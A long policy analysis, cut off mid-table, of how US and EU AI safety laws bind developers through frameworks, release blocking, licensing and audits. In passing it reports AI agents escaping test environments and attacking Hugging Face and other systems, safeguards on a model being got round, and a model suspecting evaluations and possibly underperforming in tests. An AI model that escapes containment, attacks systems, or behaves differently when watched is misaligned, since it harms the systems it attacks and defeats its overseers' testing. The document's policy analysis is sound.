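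Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and there is no known ruling on the complaint.

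A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and they might treat a safety framework the same way, but SB 53 doesn't tell them to. If they don't, a developer could publish an ambiguous rule that sounds strict and then choose the lenient reading when it wants to release a model.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI decided this itself, using proxies because it can't measure such autonomy directly. A court could check whether the company had followed its own process and reported the results honestly, but would find it much harder to establish that the conclusion was wrong. A trigger that depends on the developer's judgement has this weakness, and here the developer also wrote the trigger.

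### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In a more serious episode in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, even though the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

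California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The alleged conduct closely resembles the broken promises and false statements that SB 53 forbids, but the first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful.

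The text of SB 53 suggests why a prosecutor might prefer the older laws. The act binds a developer to its published framework but not to every internal policy, and a company may keep its most detailed rules out of the framework. Its ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk, including how the developer manages it, and statements about whether a large developer is following its framework. A misleading assurance about the security of a test environment might not fall into either category. SB 53 also provides only for a financial penalty. California wants damages and a court order making OpenAI stop the risky conduct, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

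The allegations are untested. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

The state describes that engagement differently, and its account shows how hard a broken promise could be to prove. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An outsider can see that a framework is missing or vague by reading the company's website, but proving that the company skipped a promised safeguard usually takes internal records. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of documents they publish, but doesn't require them to keep their test records.

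### Do enforceable promises lead companies to promise less?

Before SB 53, a company that published a bold safety commitment gained some goodwill and risked mainly embarrassment if it fell short. Now it also risks a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer would advise replacing "we will" with "we may", or a numerical threshold with a reference to expert judgement. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives that advice some support. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because OpenAI had defined a risk level and attached safeguards to it. It would be much harder for a watchdog to accuse a company of breaking a framework as general as xAI's.

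Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, instead called the possible violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is." He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it or change it as needed, and be honest about it. But this freedom to change the plan also means that a company that finds a commitment inconvenient can openly weaken it and stay within the law.

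Companies also face pressure to keep their frameworks strong. Staff, customers and investors may notice if a company weakens its framework, and the duty to publish each material change with reasons makes that more likely. Some companies may also want to show regulators that they take safety seriously, particularly after an accident. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in 2026 because its agents had carried out a months-long breakout before the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was a containment failure rather than legal exposure.

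In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI says it has added several safeguards, including stronger isolation for research systems and closer monitoring of models that use tools during training and testing. For an upcoming model, Astra, it required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company. It also says its framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, when proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk.

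The words "unacceptable" and "sufficiently" in that last commitment leave the main decision to OpenAI, though a company that openly ignored the commitment would be in legal trouble. If OpenAI writes the new safeguards into its framework, SB 53 requires it to keep them until it amends the framework. Otherwise it can drop them without telling anyone, provided that it doesn't mislead people about catastrophic risk. So a company could become safer without promising more, and someone who judged it only by its framework would miss the improvement.

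SB 53's effect on developers' promises is hard to separate from that of other events in its first year. OpenAI's changes followed a major security failure, and we can't tell from one company how others will respond. A fair test would compare successive versions of several companies' frameworks. It would count the commitments that an outsider could catch a company breaking rather than measure length, since a longer framework might easily contain fewer of them.

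### The case for letting developers write their own rules

SB 53 gives developers this much freedom on purpose. Governor Newsom convened a group of AI experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended an approach called "trust but verify". In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener drew on the group's recommendations to add transparency duties for the largest AI companies to the bill, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

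Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the reasoning. AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while legislators who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge. It therefore makes sense, on this view, to let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and give public bodies the power to check it. What the state learns can then inform stricter laws. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.)

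GPT-5.3-Codex also supports the case for letting developers choose their own tests. OpenAI couldn't measure long-range autonomy directly, and a legislature would have had no better method. If California had written an autonomy test into SB 53 in 2025, developers might now be spending effort on a test that researchers had abandoned. A company can replace a poor test in its own framework within days, while the legislature would have to pass an amendment.

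The argument depends on the "verify" half, where SB 53 is weakest. The act requires no outside audit and gives the state no right to test a model. If California's account of its dealings with OpenAI is accurate, even a subpoena may not produce the necessary records quickly. Ziosi and colleagues, who don't claim that the law is complete, want California to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

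The science of AI safety is immature, which is a better reason to let developers choose their methods than to let them write vague frameworks. A law could require every framework to name the capabilities the developer tests for, the threshold at which a test result would call for stronger safeguards, and what the developer would then do. The developer would still choose the tests and could replace them as the science improved. Some companies would no doubt pick thresholds they never expected to reach, but rival companies and independent researchers could criticise those choices, which is difficult when a framework contains no thresholds.

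Ziosi and colleagues treat the proper level of detail as one of the choices California faces as it implements SB 53, but it's not obvious who would make that choice. The only regulations the law expressly authorises let the state's emergency services office accept equivalent federal incident reporting rules in place of its own. Officials could publish advice on what a good framework contains, but a company would not break SB 53 merely by ignoring it.

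### Who could set a higher minimum?

The California legislature could amend SB 53 to require particular safeguards, which would bind developers whether or not they had promised them. OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked for such an amendment in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

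OpenAI may have had several motives. It said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has already paid for such measures gains if its competitors must pay too. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could protect established companies from newer ones but might also be needed. SB 53's framework duty exempts developers below its revenue threshold, so the smallest companies would avoid these costs unless legislators also widened the coverage.

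New York's RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, which Bullock thinks could in theory strengthen the act's transparency duties. For example, the department might require a framework to state a threshold for each type of catastrophic risk, if its power extends that far. But Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the federal government could. The act's usefulness will depend on rules that companies have not yet had to follow.

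The federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would explicitly let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for both frameworks and model reports. The department could find a cursory framework like xAI's inadequate and specify what it lacked. No California official clearly has that power under SB 53.

The department might not use that power, however. Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks the power is worth having, because a later government, or the same one after a frightening incident, could use it without waiting for Congress. But if the department set no minimum during the draft's three-year bar on state laws, developers might face little more than the federal version of California's duties, and no state could impose stricter ones.

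A rule about the quality of a document also doesn't ensure that the precautions it describes are strong. Commerce could require a developer to explain exactly which dangers it tests for, what results would worry it and what it would do about them. A developer could comply by describing weak precautions clearly, honestly and in detail, and then release its model.

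## When can a testing requirement stop a release?

A testing requirement can stop a release only if someone outside the company has the authority to act on a bad result, or if the law forbids release until the result is good. California's SB 53 meets neither condition. Under that law, a developer can test a model, publish alarming results and release the model the same day, unless it has promised otherwise in its own framework.

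### From disclosure to approval

Testing duties fall into a rough order of force, with the weakest at the top of this table.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report what assessments it made and what they found | SB 53's model reports |
| Testing by its own method | Run the tests it has promised | SB 53's duty to follow a framework |
| Testing to an outside standard | Use methods that someone else sets or can reject | Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
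| Government testing | Give officials access to the model | The European Commission's power to evaluate models |
| Exposure to a blocking order | Hold back or withdraw the model if an authority orders it | The Commission's power to restrict a model; the FRONTIER Act |
| Approval | Keep the model off the market until an authority agrees | The MONITOR Act |

SB 53 names no test that a developer must run, so any duty to run a particular one comes from the company's own framework.

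Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models that carry systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also do adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. The developer runs the tests, but a regulator could reject a method that researchers have abandoned. The article does not specify a test result that would keep a model off the market.

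The power to keep a model off the market comes from elsewhere in the act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall one. Such a request is stronger than it sounds, because a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission will often be acting on one that people already use.

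Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, which makes this promise similar to California's framework duty.

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill did not require anyone to approve models before release. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could then have asked a court for a fine or an injunction. That is weaker than a licence, but it would have given an official who learned of a frightening test result a rule to enforce. The governor later negotiated changes that removed the ban.

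As introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* combines fairly light duties before release with a strong emergency power. A large developer would have to follow a framework that explains how it uses test results to decide whether to deploy a model. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. The verifier would report every six months, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. These reports aren't tied to releases, so a model could come out in March when the next report wasn't due until June.

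The Secretary of Commerce could suspend that model's development or deployment if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists training among the activities such an order could halt.

The July text also has an unusual definition of adequate safety, which a developer meets if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model that might speed up cancer research could therefore pass despite a risk that would rule out a model for writing advertisements. Drug regulators reason similarly, but the developer will usually know most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to forecast them generously. Representative Trahan had revised the text by December, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and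 colleagues.

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' statement, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also describes an emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". CAISI could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

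Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

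Hashim and colleagues do not call the bill with the licence the strongest. Their judgment seems reasonable, because a licence that an official grants after reading a favourable report might stop fewer dangerous models than a blocking power held by people who have spent months testing them.

Some clauses look like a licensing requirement but are much weaker. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets up a testing programme to give Congress data for future oversight, and it bans deployment by developers that don't take part. A developer that took part and got terrible results would not obviously be breaking the law. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which an advanced AI system would stay off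 the market until it met required safety criteria.

A deadline can also undo a testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time. The institute concludes that the rule would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. If five companies each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to evaluate two, the other three companies could release theirs without a finished evaluation.

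### Who has to convince whom

Tests for dangerous capabilities often give inconclusive results, and whether the model can then be released depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a licence, the developer must show that its model is safe enough, so inconclusive results stop the release. They don't stop it if the government has to issue a blocking order, because the government must then show that the model is dangerous.

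It also matters whether the government or the company has to go to court. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would let the government block a release and leave the company to challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The model would presumably stay off the market during the case unless the court suspended the order. If the government has to sue first, the model can stay on sale while the government prepares its case. Delay therefore hurts whichever side has to sue, even if the evidence is the same.

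Deference is how far a judge accepts an agency's view. In 2024, American courts stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean, but they still generally ask whether an agency's technical findings are reasonable, not whether they would have reached the same ones. With deference, a judge who knows no virology can check whether officials considered the evidence and explained their decision, instead of having to decide which virologist is right.

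Asbestos regulation shows how heavy the government's burden of proof can be. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to justify restrictions on chemicals already in use. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, partly because the agency hadn't shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. Scientists had studied asbestos for decades by then, whereas a regulator who wants to block a new AI model may have only a few weeks of test results.

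The definition of danger can shift the burden further. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an "imminent catastrophic risk" is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present now, but the disaster could be a year away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must add something, because otherwise Congress would not have needed a separate term. A court could accept the government's literal reading, which would make the Secretary's emergency power broad, or the developer's, which would make it quite narrow.

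### The court route in Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI," Quartz reported. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill contains a much narrower power to block releases.

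Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The June framework had also listed AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

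Commerce couldn't then order the developer to stop. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from what the evaluators had said. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. If Commerce won, the court could halt the model for 45 days, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

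Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and arguably weaker than having no new law. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make an order restricting frontier development harder to get than under existing law.

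The one-sided list of harms may matter less than it seems. Before a judge weighed the harm an order might do, Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent risk of either mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the judge would be unlikely to ignore that risk. The lack of deference to Commerce is a bigger obstacle, especially combined with the word "imminent". Commerce would need experts who could quickly win an argument with the developer's scientists about the developer's own model.

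Anthropic confirmed the draft. A spokesperson said it contained proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to know what the June framework could look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. The draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Some ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing the pace of development, were so new that the company was still deciding whether and how to turn them into legislation. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

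Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates a perfect bill, but argues that a draft anchors negotiations and that this one showed what Anthropic would settle for. Hashim suspects Anthropic's motive was defensive, since the Trump administration had already targeted the company. This is a critic's inference, though such a fear would be reasonable. A judge who owes officials no deference is good protection against an official with a grudge, but would be just as hard to convince when the official was right.

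### One ambiguous result under four rules

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It gives forty volunteers a harmless laboratory-planning exercise that calls for similar skills. Nine of the twenty who use the model succeed, compared with five of the twenty who use only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time. The result is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal of help. The company's experts disagree, and the model is due for release next Monday.

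| Rule | Who decides? | What probably happens on Monday? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | It releases the model and summarises the result in its report |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It releases the model, because the Secretary has little to base an order on |
| Anthropic's October draft | The developer, unless Commerce persuades a federal judge | It releases the model, because Commerce would almost certainly lose |
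| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, with evidence from an independent organisation | The model waits until the regulator is satisfied |

The first answer could change if the developer's framework treated any sign of help as a reason to stop. The last answer assumes a regulator that takes ambiguity seriously, but a regulator under political pressure might approve the model anyway.

The rules also differ in how much reason they give the developer to resolve an ambiguous result. It could repeat the study with four hundred volunteers, which would probably give a clear answer within a couple of months. Under a licence, it has to do something similar before it can release the product. Under the other three rules, an ambiguous result does the developer no harm, while a clearer one might. A company that cares about safety, or about being sued, may run the larger study anyway. But a power to block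 releases that depends on strong evidence of danger works badly if only the developer can produce that evidence and would rather not.

### Danger before release

Release is a natural time for a test because outsiders can see it, but a company may use a model internally for months beforehand, for instance to write code or carry out research. A model that can escape or sabotage its developer's systems is dangerous from the start of that use. SB 53 gives the state only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to explain how the developer uses test results when deciding "whether to internally utilize such model", but the developer would still make the decision. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by having the government test models before internal use.

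Even that might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt complex cyberattacks, to measure their skill. Because the test itself was dangerous, a law that requires testing before use can't prevent that kind of accident unless it also requires the developer to contain the model during the test. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's draft, credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling a containment failure.

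An emergency shutdown power could help once a model has escaped. Days after the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill would let the government block a model but wouldn't require testing, so the government might learn of the danger only after the model had escaped.

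Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers testing inside a company. In the autumn of 2026, the Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption applies to such testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

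The lawyers' argument has strong support in Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market or go into service. The exemption seems to apply if a company was testing an unreleased model.

The Commission could reply that, under the same paragraph, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an attack on a real company's servers is hard to describe as a laboratory exercise. But the act defines real-world testing as the deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well either. The Commission's better argument may be Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would add little if the duty began only at release. Developers must also notify the Commission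 within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, which can happen well before release. And if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, the exclusion might not apply to that model.

A court may have to settle this. If the companies win, Article 55 will still require them to test a model properly by the time they release it in Europe, but the Commission will have little say over how safely they do so.

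### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

The US government has stopped releases without any of these bills. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. On its wording alone, it has less force than even SB 53.

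On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, Roll Call reports, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models returned on 1 July.

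An export rule that a search for AI safety legislation would miss had done what no American AI safety law could do. It also changed what "voluntary" meant when the government made a request. OpenAI soon agreed, at the government's request, to start its GPT-5.6 model with a limited preview for a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but it is a guess about motive, because OpenAI's announcement mentions only the request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

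The system is forceful but has almost no public standard. A developer can't look up which tests its model must pass, how long a review may take or what would justify a refusal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The June actions showed dramatically what follows if a company displeases the government but did little to clarify what standard it must meet, and both help to identify a binding duty.

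### When a model may recognise the test

Even a strong legal power to stop a release depends on what tests reveal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a serious limit on such testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

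The model might have behaved just as well if it hadn't suspected a test, but the testers can't easily tell, and that weakens the evidence from a good result. Anthropic itself says that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Capability tests have a different weakness. If a model produces a working cyberattack during a test, it has that capability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails, the testers may have used poor prompts or tools, or the model may have performed below its ability. Finding a dangerous capability is therefore usually more informative than not finding one, and a law that permits release only when tests find none relies on the less reliable kind of evidence.

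One response is to keep technical standards out of statutes. King argues that criteria suited to today's models will soon be wrong, and prefers to let licensed verifiers update their methods. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a related case for private verifiers, arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. But flexibility helps only if someone eventually invents better tests.

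A regulator could also rely less on the decision made at release. It could first approve a model for a small group of users, require the developer to record how the model behaves in real work, and withdraw approval if the records show problems. This is less simple than a licence, but it avoids treating one set of test results as proof. Requiring certainty would be worse, because no developer could provide it.

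### The case against licensing

Open-weight models are a particular problem for a licensing system because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. A regulator can refuse to license such a model, but it can't retrieve copies already downloaded, and a foreign developer may publish the weights without applying for a license. American companies might then wait for approval while their customers used an unlicensed foreign model. Licensing could also end the open release of powerful models in the United States, since no developer can guarantee that others won't remove the safeguards.

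Supporters of licensing can reply that a check before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so a blocking order after release may be enough. Checks before release can work against developers within the regulator's reach but do little about foreign ones, although a government could bar businesses from offering foreign developers' models commercially.

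Critics also worry that licences protect large companies. A firm with billions in revenue can pay for months of tests and lawyers, while a smaller rival may run out of money before it gets an answer. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act would do for its most demanding reviews. But King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and still escape the closest scrutiny because it had almost no revenue. King wants either high spending or high revenue to trigger that scrutiny. King also criticises the July bill for letting officials raise the compute threshold but never lower it, since a more efficient company might build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Closing these gaps would subject some younger companies to the expensive rules, so part of the critics' objection would remain.

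The events of June make it harder to dismiss the danger that officials will use licensing powers arbitrarily. An official could refuse or delay a licence because a company had criticised the government or turned down a contract. Quartz reports that Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this was why Commerce acted against its models, but a company has little chance of proving such a motive when the process is secret.

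The best reply is that the government already has this power and uses it without published rules. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A statute could require written criteria, a deadline for each decision, reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal to a court. But these safeguards would help little if the export-control power remained available alongside the licence, because an administration that lost in court could use that power instead. To protect companies from arbitrary treatment, Congress would have to limit what officials can do both inside and outside the licensing system.

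## Does an outside audit make a duty stronger?

An outside audit makes a duty stronger if it uncovers facts that the developer would not have volunteered, and if someone can act on them. Its value depends heavily on what the law requires the auditor to find out.

### Four questions for an auditor

| The auditor's question | What the auditor needs | What a clean report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the required document exist? | The developer's website | Whether the developer does what it promises |
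| Did the developer follow its own rules? | Internal records, and staff to question | Whether the rules were any good |
| Are the safeguards adequate? | The same, plus a standard of adequacy | Whether they would hold in a situation nobody considered |
| Is the model safe? | The model itself, and tests that can reveal danger | Whether the tests missed something |

Suppose a developer's framework promises one short test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, and the developer runs it. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework has to report that the developer complied. If the auditor's job is instead to check whether the safeguards are adequate, the auditor can object that such a short test would miss a lot.

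The questions lower in the table matter more, but they are also harder to answer honestly. An auditor can check records to see whether a company ran a test in March. But nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe, so an auditor legally required to say whether one is would have to guess or hedge. A modest question that auditors can answer reliably may therefore be more useful than an ambitious one.

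### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 mainly addresses the second question. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the act that covers safety frameworks, model reports and misleading statements. California and New York law have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

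The statute, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must also disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

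The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to question staff or use the model. An auditor who has a test log but can't question the engineer who ran the test could easily miss mistakes in how it was run.

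Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. They might obtain the full text in an investigation, since the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The act does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, even if the auditor recommends a better test than the one the developer promised. But breaking its own framework is a separate violation with the same penalties. If the auditor reports that the developer skipped a promised test, the Attorney General has initial evidence for a case that would otherwise take subpoenas to get.

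The act also tries to keep auditors independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Bullock expects developers to favour undemanding auditors, and thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage them from doing so. The act's penalties don't apply to auditors. Bullock still calls the audit provisions well designed and attributes the problem to Illinois's limited capacity to run such a complex programme.

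### Standards that don't exist yet

Accountants follow established "generally accepted auditing standards" when they check financial statements. Illinois's audit duty uses the same phrase, but no equivalent standards exist for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticized OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework, which also include third-party audits. It found that the most important requirements rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The trade group Chamber of Progress opposed Illinois's audit duty as "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

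The criticism is strongest for audits that judge whether safeguards are adequate. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer did what it promised, and auditors in other fields have long experience with such checks. They sample records, compare them with what staff say and document the evidence. These methods would probably reveal that a developer had skipped a promised test, but they would help much less in deciding whether it had kept a vague promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

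The accounting profession has started to adapt. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint service from the accountants' institute AICPA and a certification body called AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The service falls well short of judging whether a laboratory could contain a model that tries to escape, but an Illinois auditor in 2028 may have more methods to draw on than one would today.

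### Why California and New York dropped their audits

California has tried to require audits twice. SB 1047 would have made developers hire an auditor every year. An earlier version of SB 53 contained a similar duty, starting in 2030, but legislators removed it in September 2025, shortly before the final vote. TechCrunch reported that technology companies had opposed such audits in other bills as too burdensome. New York's RAISE bill also originally required an annual audit, which its drafters cut before the legislature passed it in June 2025.

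The companies' objections are easier to document than the sponsors' reasons for conceding. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because both duties applied only to large developers. The lack of standards and qualified auditors was a more serious problem. California's sponsor also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, which was a good reason to give up a contested clause.

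A year later, Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic backed. After Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, legislators clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information, according to Capitol News Illinois. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. A delay gives the auditing profession time to develop while preserving demand for audits, much of which would disappear if the duty were deleted.

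### Who may act as an auditor?

The federal proposals differ most over who decides that an auditor is fit for the work.

| Text | Who may audit? | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Did the developer comply? |
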